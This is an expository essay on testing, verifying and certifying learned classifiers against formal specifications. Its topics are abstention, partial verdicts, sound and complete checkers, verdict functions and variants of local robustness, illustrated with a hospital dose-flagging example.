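# Certifying learned classifiers against formal specifications when they return only partial verdicts

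## Learned classifiers, specifications and certification

A learned classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a small fixed set of categories, using a rule derived from examples by an automatic process called training. Spam filters and the programs that read traffic signs for cars are learned classifiers. Many return a bare verdict, which is a label such as "spam", "stop sign" or "harmful" without reasons. Some abstain, giving no definite verdict on certain inputs. People who rely on a classifier want to know whether it conforms to a specification, meaning that the specification allows everything the classifier does within a stated scope. Engineers have decades of practice in checking this for ordinary software, but much of that practice depends on being able to open the program and find its rule, which usually can't be done with a learned classifier.

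### Scores and verdicts

Most of the classifiers discussed in this field are neural networks. For checking purposes, a network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns a score for each category. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers (the weights, which are set by training), adds constants, and passes the results through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. The final layer often rescales the scores so that they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and people then read them as probabilities.

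Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, turns scores into a verdict with a function called class, which returns the position of the largest score, so class(0.8, 0.2) = 1 and class(0.3, 0.7) = 2. With only two categories, the designer can instead keep a single score and compare it with a fixed threshold to choose the label.

This last step discards information. Suppose a hospital has a classifier that scores prescriptions for overdose risk and flags any that score 0.5 or more. Prescriptions that score 0.51 and 0.99 both get the verdict "flag". A tiny change to the input might flip the first verdict, but someone who sees only verdicts can't tell. Some services also return the scores. The reference page for OpenAI's *Moderations*, a service that screens text and images for harmful content, lists category scores in the response next to a field named "flagged".

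In *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) studied how well an evaluator can measure a classifier's calibration without seeing its scores. Calibration is the degree to which things scored 0.8 really happen 80% of the time. The evaluator can pick a threshold and learn whether an input's score reaches it. Ten such queries about the same input would locate its score to within about a thousandth, by repeated halving, but the researchers allowed only one query per input. With N labelled examples, their upper bound on the mean squared error shrinks like N^(-2/5), compared with N^(-2/3) for an evaluator who sees the scores. Reducing the bound a hundredfold therefore takes 100,000 times as many examples without scores and 1,000 times as many with them. These are upper bounds, so a better method might do better.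 The evaluator in this setting can also choose the threshold, which the user of a service with one fixed threshold can't do.

### Preconditions and postconditions

A specification is a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Say the hospital's rule is that the classifier must flag every prescription of a certain painkiller above 4,000 mg a day. The precondition picks out the inputs that the rule covers (dose above 4,000 mg), and the postcondition says what must then be true of the output (the verdict is "flag"). In Albarghouthi's notation, with the call to the classifier f in the middle:

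{ dose(x) > 4000 }  v ← f(x)  { v = flag }

This means that for any input x that makes the precondition true, the postcondition is true when v is the classifier's output on x. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) expresses the same idea with sets, requiring that f(x) belong to a set Y whenever x belongs to a set X.

The rule requires nothing when its precondition is false. *SpecRL* (2026), a paper on generating specifications for programs, states explicitly that a specification of this form then allows any output. So a classifier that flags every prescription, including one for 10 mg, conforms to the hospital's rule. To exclude it, the hospital has to add a second rule, perhaps that any prescription below 3,000 mg must pass. Both verdicts are then acceptable between 3,000 and 4,000 mg. This is why a specification is in general a relation between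 inputs and outputs, in which an input need not have a single right answer.

Neither rule specifies how the classifier reaches its verdict. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of a standard language for writing such rules about neural networks, makes this a design principle. A query constrains the mathematical function that the network computes but not its internal architecture, so engineers can restructure or re-export a model without rewriting the query.

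### No line of code states the rule

A programmer would implement the hospital's first rule as one line of code that flags any dose above 4,000. A reviewer could compare that line with the requirement and see that they match. To get a learned version, someone collects thousands of old prescriptions with pharmacists' decisions attached. A training program then adjusts the weights until the outputs mostly match those decisions, but the resulting classifier need not contain the number 4,000 anywhere.

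The result is still an exact set of instructions, as Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks*, but not a readable one. Bollig gives two toy networks, each with two inputs, three hidden ReLU units and one output. In the first, the weights are all 1, −1 or 0, and a patient reader can work out that the network computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs. The second has weights like 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93.

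The network fails on the inputs −5 and −3, although it looks like an approximate maximum function. All three middle units output 0, which leaves only the constant in the last layer, so the network returns 0.07 instead of −3. Discovering this takes arithmetic even with nine weights, and networks in practical use can have millions.

So there is no design to compare with the requirement, and often no full requirement either. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, ask what the specification would be for the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes humans from other objects. In Albarghouthi's view, engineers use deep learning for such tasks precisely because nobody can define them mathematically. People can write down only parts of the requirement, such as the dose rule or local robustness, which requires that small changes to a given input leave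 the verdict unchanged.

Aviation regulators have tried to fill the gap with evidence about training. A paper by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposes shifting assurance towards the data and the learning process, an approach it calls "learning assurance" (quoted in Aviation Today, 2021). EASA saw the main difficulty as guaranteeing that what a system learns from sampled data carries over to the data it receives in operation. This evidence is indirect, because good data makes a classifier more likely to meet its specification but doesn't establish whether it flags every prescription above the limit.

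### Testing, verification and certification

Testing checks the classifier's behaviour by running it on some inputs and looking at the outputs. The hospital might run it on 10,000 prescriptions above 4,000 mg and check that it flags each one. NIST's *Conformance Testing 101*, a short guide from the US standards institute, explains that one failed test proves that a product does not conform, but passing every test does not prove that it conforms, because the product may break the specification in a case the tests did not cover. For example, Bollig's second network would pass a test for "maximum" on the three positive pairs if the test tolerated an error of 0.25, but its output for the pair −5 and −3 is off by more than 3.

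Verification tries to show that a rule holds for all inputs in a set. A test executes the program and a proof only analyses its text, as Huang, Meyer and Oriol put it in *Combining Tests and Proofs for Better Software Verification* (2026); for a network, the "text" is the weights. The set can be infinite, for instance every dose between 4,000 and 20,000 mg combined with every body weight between 40 and 150 kg. Seshia and colleagues describe a verifier as a program that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and answers yes or no, usually with a counterexample when the answer is no. (They use "formal verification" broadly enough to include simulations that merely hunt for violations, so the phrase alone does not guarantee a proof.)

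Some methods fall in between. *ProCerDCL* (2026) presents a statistical check for changes introduced when a compiler, the software that converts a network into fast machine code, optimises the network. A "yes" puts an upper bound on the probability of a violation when inputs come from one stated distribution. It permits rare violations and guarantees nothing about the worst case. The hospital could therefore have a good guarantee about typical prescriptions but none about a rare fatal one.

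Certification is a decision by a responsible body, such as an aviation authority, that the tests, proofs and other evidence are sufficient. Even with a proof, someone has to judge whether the rule was the right one and whether the set of inputs matches the use. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between tests, which yield observations, and an audit, which judges whether the evidence is adequate for a stated claim. The claim has to name the system, the behaviour, the conditions and the criterion for acceptance. "Version 3 flags every adult prescription above 4,000 mg that arrives through the electronic form" would qualify, but "The classifier is reliable" would not. Research papers also use "certify" in a much narrower sense. *ProCerDCL* reports that its method "certifies" 199 of 200 inputs in one experiment,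 meaning that the statistical check succeeded on them.

### Sound and complete checkers

A checker is any procedure that approves some systems and withholds approval from others. It is sound if everything it approves has the property being checked, and complete if it approves everything that has the property. Either is trivial to achieve alone. Bertrand Meyer notes in Communications of the ACM that a checker that rejects every case is sound and one that accepts every case is complete, but both are useless.

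A fast checker that tracks the range of each unit in a network separately is sound but incomplete. Suppose a network takes a dose d in grams, computes 2d in one unit and d in another, and subtracts the second from the first to get its score, which is therefore d. It flags scores of 4 or more, so it flags every dose from 5 to 9 grams. For those doses, the checker finds that the first unit lies between 10 and 18 and the second between 5 and 9, so its computed range for the difference is 10 − 9 = 1 to 18 − 5 = 13. Since 1 is below the threshold, the checker can't approve the network. The range is too wide because the calculation ignores the fact that both units depend on the same dose. The checker's approvals are still trustworthy, because the true scores always lie inside the computed range. Liu and colleagues call this over-approximation, and many of the verification methods they survey accept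 the resulting incompleteness in exchange for speed.

A test suite can also serve as a checker, if the rule is "approve unless some test fails". If the tests are correct, a conforming classifier passes them all, so this checker is complete. It is unsound for the reason NIST gives.

Meyer argues that when a tool cannot be both sound and complete, soundness matters more, since a missed error does more damage than a false alarm, though he adds that in practice people abandon a tool that raises too many false alarms. He also warns that the two terms swap meanings if the question changes from "does this system have the good property?" to "does it have the bad one?". Liu and colleagues' formal definition of completeness is a little stricter than the one above, because it requires that a solver never answer "unknown", even about a network that breaks the rule.

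Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is both sound and complete for any interesting property of programs in general. The theorem does not apply to simple layered networks, because they contain no open-ended loops. Bollig proves that an algorithm can always decide any property of ReLU networks that is expressible in linear arithmetic over the real numbers. The obstacle is running time. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that exact verification is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property, so no known method is fast in every case, and that networks of more than a few million neurons remain a challenge.

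### Levels of access

Which of these methods a checker can use depends on how much of the classifier it can see.

- With verdicts only, the checker submits inputs and reads labels. That is enough for testing and for statistical bounds on how often failures occur. It can leave very basic things open. Du, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Label Forensics*, dealt with undocumented text classifiers that return a bare label, where an investigator first has to work out what the label means. Their method builds up a collection of sentences that reliably draw a given label, and on average about 92% of the sentences it generated did so.
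- With scores, the checker can also see how near each verdict came to the threshold, measure calibration directly, and steer its search for failures by nudging an input and keeping the change if the score moves the right way. Attacks that use scores are generally stronger than attacks that use labels alone, according to *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026).
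- With weights, the checker can calculate which small change to an input moves the score fastest, where a checker with only scores has to estimate it. It can also attempt a proof about every input in a region. Without the weights or some other trustworthy knowledge of the function's shape, that kind of proof is out of reach, unless the set of inputs is small enough to try them all.

The usual names for these levels of access are inconsistent. Research on attacks uses "black-box" for access to either labels or scores, whereas *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) classes access to a model's log-probabilities, which are scores in logarithmic form, as "grey-box". Owotogbe and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to the code, documentation, training data and internal test results. Learning assurance depends on this kind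 of material, which cannot be obtained by querying the model.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that third-party access to the most advanced AI systems was often limited to sending queries and reading outputs, and that developers decided whether to grant it. An outside checker with only this access can test the system but lacks the weights needed to prove anything about it formally.

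## What makes a verdict partial

A verdict is partial if it omits its grounds, leaves the case undecided, or settles only part of what the specification asks. For example, the hospital's classifier might flag a prescription without giving a reason, pass the case to a pharmacist instead of judging it, or report a dosing problem without indicating whether the dose is too high or too low. Omitting the reason doesn't affect whether the label is right, but a classifier can look better than it is if it omits all or part of the answer.

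### A label without grounds

Suppose the classifier looks at only two facts, whether the dose is high and whether the patient is over 75, and it flags a high dose for an 80-year-old. That label fits a classifier that flags every high dose, one that flags every patient over 75, and one that flags only the combination. With four possible inputs and two labels, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible classifiers, and this verdict rules out half of them. Verdicts on the other three inputs would identify the classifier. With 30 yes-or-no facts, though, there are more than a billion possible inputs. Someone who has tried a thousand of them can't be certain about any of the rest without knowing more about the classifier.

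*A Logic of "Black Box" Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2022) builds a formal logic on this idea. It represents a black box as the set of all classifiers that fit what an observer knows so far. The observer knows a statement about the real classifier only if it holds for every member of that set. In the example, the observer knows that the classifier flagged the 80-year-old's prescription, but not that the high dose was necessary for the flag, because some classifiers in the set would have flagged a low dose for the same patient.

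Testing the dose rule requires only the label, not the grounds. Grounds matter more to a doctor who wants to challenge a particular verdict, or to a checker who wants to predict the next one.

### Abstention

A classifier that may decline to answer is called selective. In the notation of Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, it consists of an ordinary classifier f and a selection function g that decides whether to release the label:

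(f, g)(x) = f(x) if g(x) = 1, and "don't know" if g(x) = 0

Two numbers describe how well a classifier that returns partial verdicts performs. Coverage is the share of inputs that get a definite verdict, and selective risk is the error rate among those verdicts.

Suppose the hospital runs 100 prescriptions through its classifier, which answers 60, gets 3 of those wrong, and abstains on the other 40. The answer rate is 60%, and the error rate among answers is 3/60, or 5%. But the error rate among all prescriptions is only 3%, and a supplier could truthfully quote that figure too. The hospital has to specify which error rate it wants to limit.

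The hospital also has to decide how to trade errors against abstentions. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) compares several ways to do this. The oldest, which the engineer C. K. Chow proposed in 1970, assigns a penalty to each abstention. If a wrong verdict costs the hospital 20 times as much as a pharmacist's review, the classifier should answer only when its chance of error is below 1 in 20. The hospital can instead cap the error rate among answers and maximize the answer rate, or set a minimum answer rate and minimize the error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer to cap the error rate, because a realistic penalty for abstaining is often hard to set. Their example is an autopilot that disengages itself while someone is being driven.

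The classifier must abstain on some minimum number of cases, however the hospital sets the trade-off. Suppose it would get 15 of the 100 prescriptions wrong if it answered them all. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a lower bound on the share of cases that any valid method must decline, (μ − α)/(1 − α), where μ is the error rate without abstention and α is the target error rate. Here the bound is (0.15 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 10.5%, so the classifier must decline at least 11 prescriptions. It could reach that minimum only if it abstained solely on cases it would get wrong. In the example, it abstained on 40, of which it would have got 12 wrong and 28 right.

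Real networks show a similar gap. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their method on a network that misclassified about 6.5% of the images in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small photographs. The method ranks labelled examples by the network's largest score, then searches for a threshold that keeps a statistical upper bound on the error rate among answered images below a target. With a target of 1%, the classifier answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. By the formula above, it would have needed to decline only about 5.5% of the images if its ranking had been perfect, but it declined 21.4%. With a target of 5%, it answered 96%. The guarantee holds with probability 99.9%, provided new images come from the same source as the labelled sample.

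A classifier may abstain for more than one reason. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes ambiguity, where a mistake is likely, from novelty, where the input is unlike the training data. For example, a dose close to the limit is ambiguous, while a prescription for a drug absent from the training data is novel. A threshold on the score may miss novel inputs, because a network can give high scores to inputs unlike any it was trained on.

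### An answer to part of the question

A classifier that answers every case can still give partial verdicts. For example, it may return several possible labels for one case, such as "overdose or interaction". *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) describes a system that first decides whether to accept an input, then returns a set of labels for each input it accepts, aiming to keep the sets small. A set of two labels may be enough to justify holding a prescription back without identifying what the pharmacist needs to fix.

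A verdict can also be partial because its labels are coarse. If a classifier reports only "dosing problem", its verdicts can't reveal whether it confuses overdoses with underdoses. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, studied this problem in software that sorts security alerts by attack technique. Techniques belong to broader groups called tactics, and a system can look more accurate by naming only the tactic. Li proves that when the error rate on tactics is zero, the error rate on techniques can still be anything up to 100%.

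Li's main accounting result covers coarse labels and abstention together. Each error that a classifier would make if forced to give a fine-grained answer every time becomes a visible error, an abstention, or a mistake hidden by a coarse label. In the hospital's example there were 15 such errors, 3 among the answers and 12 among the abstentions. Suppose 2 of the 3 were confusions between overdose and underdose. If the classifier reports "dosing problem" instead, those 2 errors are hidden, 1 stays visible, and 12 remain among the abstentions. The error rate among answers falls from 5% to 1.7%, although the classifier has not improved.

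### When the system must answer

In the extreme case, a classifier abstains on every input. It then satisfies the rule "if the classifier gives a definite verdict, the verdict is correct", because it never gives a definite verdict. The same is true of any rule that only forbids wrong verdicts. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) note in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that rejecting everything trivially achieves zero risk.

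Replacing "never" with a percentage doesn't fix the problem. Suppose the hospital requires that at most 5% of all prescriptions get a wrong verdict. A classifier that answers 5 out of 100 and gets all 5 wrong meets the requirement. Li found a real case in which a classifier met its error target in one training run by handling no alerts. Twenty retraining runs did not confirm that the classifier was inherently unable to handle any, but a classifier that handled none would have met the error target every time.

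The remedy is to require a minimum answer rate as well. Li shows that if wrong verdicts make up at most 5% of all cases and the classifier answers at least 80%, then at least 75% of cases get a correct answer, and the error rate among answers is at most 0.05/0.80 = 6.25%. The answer rate must be estimated from a sample, so Li subtracts a margin from the observed rate. If the classifier answers 84% of 1,000 randomly drawn prescriptions, the hospital can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 80.1%.

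Sometimes nobody can honestly certify both limits. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) works out when this happens if some inputs in use are of a kind the calibration data did not cover. Say the hospital wants an answer rate of at least 80% and an error among answers of at most 5%. If 24 of every 100 prescriptions are of an unfamiliar kind, the classifier can abstain on 20 of them and answer the other 4. Even if all 4 are wrong, that is 4 errors in 80 answers, or 5%. With 25 unfamiliar prescriptions, it must answer at least 5 of them, and all 5 could be wrong, which would put the error over the limit. Beyond that point, any valid procedure must almost always refuse to issue a certificate.

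Guaranteeing zero errors is harder still. El-Yaniv and Wiener analyse a strategy that answers only when every candidate rule consistent with the training examples gives the same label. If the true rule is one of the candidates, the strategy never errs, and no other error-free strategy can answer more often. Its answer rate approaches 100% as the number of examples grows if the list of candidates is finite, but this is not guaranteed in general when there are infinitely many. Even for classifiers that divide inputs with a straight line or flat plane, some distributions of inputs force any learner that guarantees zero errors to abstain on everything.

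A minimum answer rate also doesn't specify which cases must get answers. The hospital's classifier could reach 80% by answering for every adult and abstaining on every child. The hospital could prevent this by setting a separate minimum for children. It could also require a definite verdict on every prescription above 10,000 mg.

### Pass, fail and inconclusive

The verdicts so far have been the classifier's own, but a tester's verdict on the classifier can also be partial. Traditionally, this verdict is pass, fail or inconclusive. Hierons, in *Verdict Functions in Testing with a Fault Domain or Test Hypotheses*, gives the example of a test that opens a connection over an unreliable network and then tries an operation. If the connection never opens, the tester has seen no failure but hasn't tested the operation, so the verdict is inconclusive.

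An abstention by the classifier is different from an inconclusive test. If the hospital requires a verdict above 10,000 mg, the test fails when the classifier abstains at 12,000 mg but passes when it abstains at 3,500 mg, where no rule requires a verdict. A test can also be inconclusive when the classifier gives a definite verdict, for example if it flags a child's prescription but the right answer depends on the child's weight, which nobody recorded.

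Microsoft's *Test Results and Conformance*, part of the documentation for the testing tool Spec Explorer, gives exact rules for when a test passes, fails or is inconclusive. The tool compares a system with a model of how it should behave, and the model marks certain states as acceptable places to stop. A test passes only if it ends in one of those states. It fails if the system responds wrongly or doesn't respond when the model expects it to. A test is inconclusive if, for example, it reaches a preset limit partway through, so the result depends partly on the tester's settings.

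### Judging several runs together

Testers usually attach a verdict to each run. Hierons argues that they should judge the whole set of runs, because two runs can reveal a fault that neither reveals alone. He calls a rule that assigns one verdict to a set of observations a verdict function. It works with a fault domain, which is a set of models that the tester believes to include the real system. Each observation eliminates the models that could not have produced it, and the verdict depends on which models are left:

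| Models left in the fault domain | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only models that conform | correct |
| Only models that do not conform | incorrect |
| Some of each | uncertain |
| None | inconsistent |

The hospital's two rules require the classifier to flag doses above 4,000 mg and pass doses below 3,000 mg. Suppose the tester knows that the classifier applies a single cutoff dose, but not where the cutoff is or whether someone has swapped the two labels by mistake. If the classifier flags 3,200 mg, the verdict is "uncertain", because a correct classifier with a cutoff of 3,100 mg would do the same. If it passes 3,800 mg in another run, the verdict on that run alone is also "uncertain", because a correct classifier might have its cutoff at 3,900 mg. But no correctly labelled classifier with one cutoff can do both, so the labels must be swapped. The verdict on the two runs together is therefore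 "incorrect", even though neither output broke a rule.

If the classifier then flags 3,900 mg, no single cutoff fits the results, whether the flagged values are meant to lie above it or below it. The verdict becomes "inconsistent", which means the tester was wrong to assume a single cutoff.

The method can also show that a system is correct. If the classifier passes 3,000 mg and flags 4,000 mg, every model left in the fault domain conforms, so two tests are enough to show that it is correct at all doses. This doesn't contradict NIST's warning about untested cases, because the assumption of a single cutoff covers the untested doses. Without any such assumption, Hierons's scheme can return only "incorrect", if some run breaks a rule, or "uncertain" otherwise. Testers of neural networks are usually in this position, since they rarely know anything as strong as "it has one cutoff".

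Hierons's main example is a machine that the tester believes has at most four internal states. Two permitted runs together show that a conforming machine would need at least five, so this one must be faulty. Exact verdicts can require a lot of computation, since finding the smallest conforming machine that fits the observations is NP-hard for such machines. Hierons suggests using estimates that need less computation, which may return "uncertain" more often but never a wrong "correct" or "incorrect".

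### An indeterminate audit is not a pass

In *Operational Identity*, Case (2026) asks what an auditor may conclude when an audit reaches no result. The systems being audited store records, such as legal rules, and have to determine when two records refer to the same thing. Case's audit compares a system's declared policy with what its software does. The system fails if the audit finds a pair of records that the policy treats as the same and the software treats as different. This could happen if, for example, a reworded rule counts as the same rule under the policy, but the software assigns a new identifier whenever the text changes.

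The audit returns "indeterminate" if the auditor can't establish what the comparison needs, perhaps because part of the history is missing or the owner has not disclosed the component that makes the decision. Case's rule is that such a result has the same standing as no examination and does not support any claim of conformance. This is because privacy, security and trade secrets often block audits, and if auditors reported blocked audits together with passes, a system that nobody could examine would look like one that had passed. An outside auditor of a learned classifier may only be able to send queries, which can easily make the result indeterminate.

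Case also shows that a pass can later become a failure. Suppose three records have different identifiers and no recorded history connects them. The policy treats them as three separate things, so the system passes. Later, someone adds entries showing that all three are versions of one rule. The system now fails because the added history changes what the declared policy requires, although neither the software nor the three records have changed. With Hierons's best verdict functions, "correct" can only change to "inconsistent" as runs accumulate, never to "incorrect", because the specification stays fixed.

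### Why a certified yes or no is not always possible

Jülich (2026), in *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act*, argues that some systems must be able to return "undetermined". His main concern is AI systems that answer questions of public importance, such as whether a government minister is corrupt. He borrows from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that nobody may assert a mathematical statement without a construction that proves it. Jülich applies a similar standard to machines. A system may answer yes or no only if it attaches a witness, meaning something that lets a separate checker confirm that particular verdict. (He calls the complete package a certificate.)

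The formal part of the argument, which he calls a design lemma, concerns an interface that answers one fixed yes-or-no question about each case. It has three premises:

1. For every case within its declared scope, the interface returns yes or no within a fixed budget of time and computation.
2. Every yes comes with a witness that establishes the claim, and every no comes with a witness that refutes it. Failing to find evidence for the claim does not count as refuting it.
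3. The record that the interface produces for each case is finite, and a mechanical check can find the valid witness in it within the same budget.

If all three premises hold, we can decide any case in the scope by running the interface, searching its record for the first witness that passes the check, and reporting the answer that witness supports. The first premise guarantees that the interface finishes with an answer, the second that there is a witness to find, and the third that the search succeeds. This is a decision procedure, meaning a method that settles every case in a finite number of steps. If no such procedure exists for the question, no interface can satisfy all three premises.

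The proof is short because the premises already contain most of the conclusion, and Jülich himself sees its value in the choice it forces on designers. If the third premise holds and there is no decision procedure, a designer has to compromise by issuing some verdicts without witnesses, treating a lack of proof as a "no", excluding the difficult cases from the system's scope, or returning "undetermined" for them. The lemma alone doesn't favour the last option over the others, but Jülich recommends it because he thinks verdicts of public importance need witnesses.

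The lemma also depends on the time budget. A decidable question, like the ones about ReLU networks in Bollig's proof, can still have no decision procedure that meets the deadline. A verifier that times out and returns "unknown" faces the same limit.

Jülich illustrates "undetermined" with an imaginary chatbot and a minister who may have taken bribes. One condition for serious corruption in his example is that the payments reached $500,000. Early records show only that the total was between $300,000 and $800,000, so the condition is unsettled. A congressional committee later obtains documents that narrow the range to between $760,000 and $840,000, so the condition is met. The committee's report also settles the remaining conditions, and the chatbot may answer yes. Jülich adds that this case doesn't satisfy the assumptions of the lemma, because later findings can overturn public evidence but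 not a proof.

### Is reliability enough?

One objection is that a reliable system needs none of this. People trust thermometers without asking what each reading is based on, and a chatbot that is right 99% of the time might deserve the same trust.

Jülich replies that reliability is a property of the process, or of a class of cases, and gives a citizen nothing to examine in the particular answer. Someone who thinks this answer is one of the 1% has no evidence to dispute and no standard to question. A journalist or an expert can be held to account through corrections, liability and loss of reputation, but often nobody is clearly responsible for a machine's verdict. Later audits can correct individual decisions, but they don't reach the many people who saw the verdict and never contested it. He also cites an experiment on political searches in which cues such as cited sources did not make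 people significantly more likely to choose to verify an answer.

The reply is strongest for the cases Jülich has in mind, where a verdict affects someone's rights or a public debate. It gives little reason to demand a witness from a spam filter, and he doesn't claim that it does. Even in serious cases, his rule may withhold many correct verdicts. If a system is right 99% of the time but can produce witnesses for only 40% of cases, it would have to withhold its verdicts on the other 60%, most of which would have been right. He accepts that this has consequences. A benefits office may face a legal deadline while its system returns "undetermined", and people with incomplete records may get that result more often than others. Nor does a witness guarantee that a verdict is true. If the committee in the bribery example were corrupt, its report could still meet the declared standard.

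### "Undetermined" and the rejection threshold

Jülich insists that "undetermined" is different from an ordinary abstention, although the two can look alike. Geifman and El-Yaniv describe an ideal selective classifier as having a "dial" for the error rate. The operator chooses a target, which determines the threshold for answering. So whether a given prescription gets an answer depends on how many errors the hospital will tolerate across all prescriptions. If the hospital relaxes its target from 1% to 5%, the classifier will start to answer some cases it used to decline, although nobody has learned anything new about them.

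Jülich's scheme fixes the conditions for "undetermined" in advance, and they concern the evidence in the particular case. The system must return "undetermined" whenever valid witnesses support neither answer or both. It must also report the reason, such as missing public records, a computed range that is too wide, or an exhausted budget. The bribery verdict changed because new documents arrived. "Undetermined" is not a third truth value, because the minister either acted corruptly or did not, whatever the system is entitled to assert.

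Jülich's scheme has adjustable settings too, so the difference is smaller than it first appears. Someone has to choose the scope, the budget, the standard of evidence and thresholds such as the $500,000, and changing any of them can change how often the system returns "undetermined". He therefore wants outside auditors to be able to inspect these settings and any changes to them. He describes two deployments of the chatbot with the same reported fall in abstentions. In one, the fall came from obtaining records that settled cases previously left open, and in the other it came from declaring every question that depends on a congressional finding out of scope.

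## Writing a specification for a learned classifier

The hospital could write its dose rule as a formula because the dose is one of the classifier's inputs. A classifier that detects pedestrians receives only pixel values, and nobody has a formula over pixels that is true exactly when an image shows a pedestrian. A verifier therefore usually cannot check whether a label is correct. Researchers have proposed several substitute properties that it can check, but each allows some wrong labels.

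### Why nobody can define "pedestrian"

*CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) describes the problem for a self-driving car. The rule should cover every image that contains a pedestrian, whatever the weather or camera angle, but no exact description of that set exists. Any grid of pixel values is technically an image, and most are noise. Applying the rule to even a single image requires knowing whether it contains a pedestrian, which is what the classifier is supposed to determine.

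Stop signs raise the same difficulty. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that a formula would have to describe every possible position, shape and orientation of a sign in terms of pixels.

A collection of labelled photographs is precise, but it specifies the verdicts on those photographs only. (Some collision-avoidance networks are an exception, because engineers trained them to imitate a complete lookup table, which can serve as a full specification.)

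### Local robustness

The most common substitute starts from one reference input, x*, and requires the same verdict for everything close to it. In the notation of Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, slightly simplified:

for every x: if dist(x*, x) ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(x*)

The distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, every pixel may change by up to 0.05 at the same time. Verifiers obtain a proof by reasoning about the whole neighbourhood at once. The proof guarantees that no change of that size to that image can alter the verdict, so it rules out adversarial examples of that size, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make the network misclassify them.

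A specification over a neighbourhood of a picture doesn't cover the same picture moved one pixel to the left, though a person would hardly notice the difference. If the picture is a white stroke on a black background, the shift turns some black pixels white, so the distance is 1, and the shifted picture is outside any neighbourhood of practical size.

The formula can also require the wrong thing inside the neighbourhood. Suppose the hospital's classifier flags doses above 4,000 mg and passes the rest, which conforms to both of the hospital's rules. It isn't robust around a reference dose of 4,010 mg with ε = 20 mg, because it flags 4,010 mg and passes 3,990 mg. Whoever chooses ε must already know how far an input can move before the right verdict might change.

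A network can also be robust and still be wrong. The formula compares f(x) with f(x*), the network's own output on the reference input, so the property holds even if the network classifies a stop sign and every nearby image as a speed limit sign. A classifier that approves every prescription is robust at every input, for every ε. One remedy is to replace f(x*) with a label c assigned by a person, so that the network must also classify x* correctly. If that label is wrong, the specification requires the network to misclassify x*.

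### Variants that use confidence

Local robustness treats a hesitant mistake like a confident one. Afzal and colleagues add the network's confidence, which they calculate from the scores y₁, …, yₘ:

confidence in label t = 100 · exp(yₜ) / (exp(y₁) + … + exp(yₘ))

One of their networks labels a photograph "horse" with 85.64% confidence, but changing each pixel by at most 16/255 can change the label to "deer", with 24.13% confidence. This violates ordinary robustness. The network still satisfies a "relaxed" version, which allows misclassifications with confidence below 80%, because all the misclassified images in the neighbourhood have low confidence. For another photograph, the label stays "ship" throughout the neighbourhood, but confidence falls from 96.17% to 22.21%. This satisfies ordinary robustness but violates "strong" robustness.

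| Variant | Requirement for every x within ε of x* | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | Same label as x*, or confidence below τ | A wrong label at 79% when τ is 80 |
| Strong | If confidence at x* is at least τ₁: same label, with confidence above τ₂ | Any verdicts at all around an x* with confidence below τ₁ |
| Smooth | Confidence in the label of x* changes by less than τ | With τ = 10, that label drops from 40% to 35%, a rival rises from 35% to 40%, and the verdict flips |
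| Top-k | The k highest-scoring labels are the same set | With k = 2, a "7" becomes a "9" because both were already in the top two |

Relaxed robustness suits a classifier that abstains. If the system gives no answer whenever its confidence is below 80%, the property guarantees that every definite verdict in the neighbourhood matches the verdict on x*. The property suits a system that always returns a label less well, because the user sees "deer" without knowing that the confidence was 24%.

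Verifiers mostly work with linear comparisons and have difficulty with exponentials, so Afzal and colleagues replace "confidence below τ" with "the label leads the runner-up by less than δ", where δ = −ln(100/τ − 1). For τ = 80, δ is about 1.39. A smaller lead guarantees confidence below 80%, but a larger lead doesn't guarantee confidence above it. With ten labels, a lead of 1.39 can occur with confidence as low as 31%. A proof of relaxed robustness is therefore trustworthy, but a reported violation may be a low-confidence mistake that the specification was meant to ignore. They encode the whole condition as a few extra layers on the network so that existing verifiers can handle it. They tested the method on 8,870 benchmark problems, using networks with up to 138 million parameters.

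### Do neighbourhoods reach new inputs?

All of these variants cover inputs close to known ones. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, object that new inputs are rarely that close. They give an example from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. For one test image of a 1, the nearest training image is 0.5294 away. But an adversarial example that the network classifies as an 8 is only 0.2 from that training image. Any neighbourhood around the training image in which the verdict stays the same must therefore have a radius below 0.2, which is too small to include the test image.

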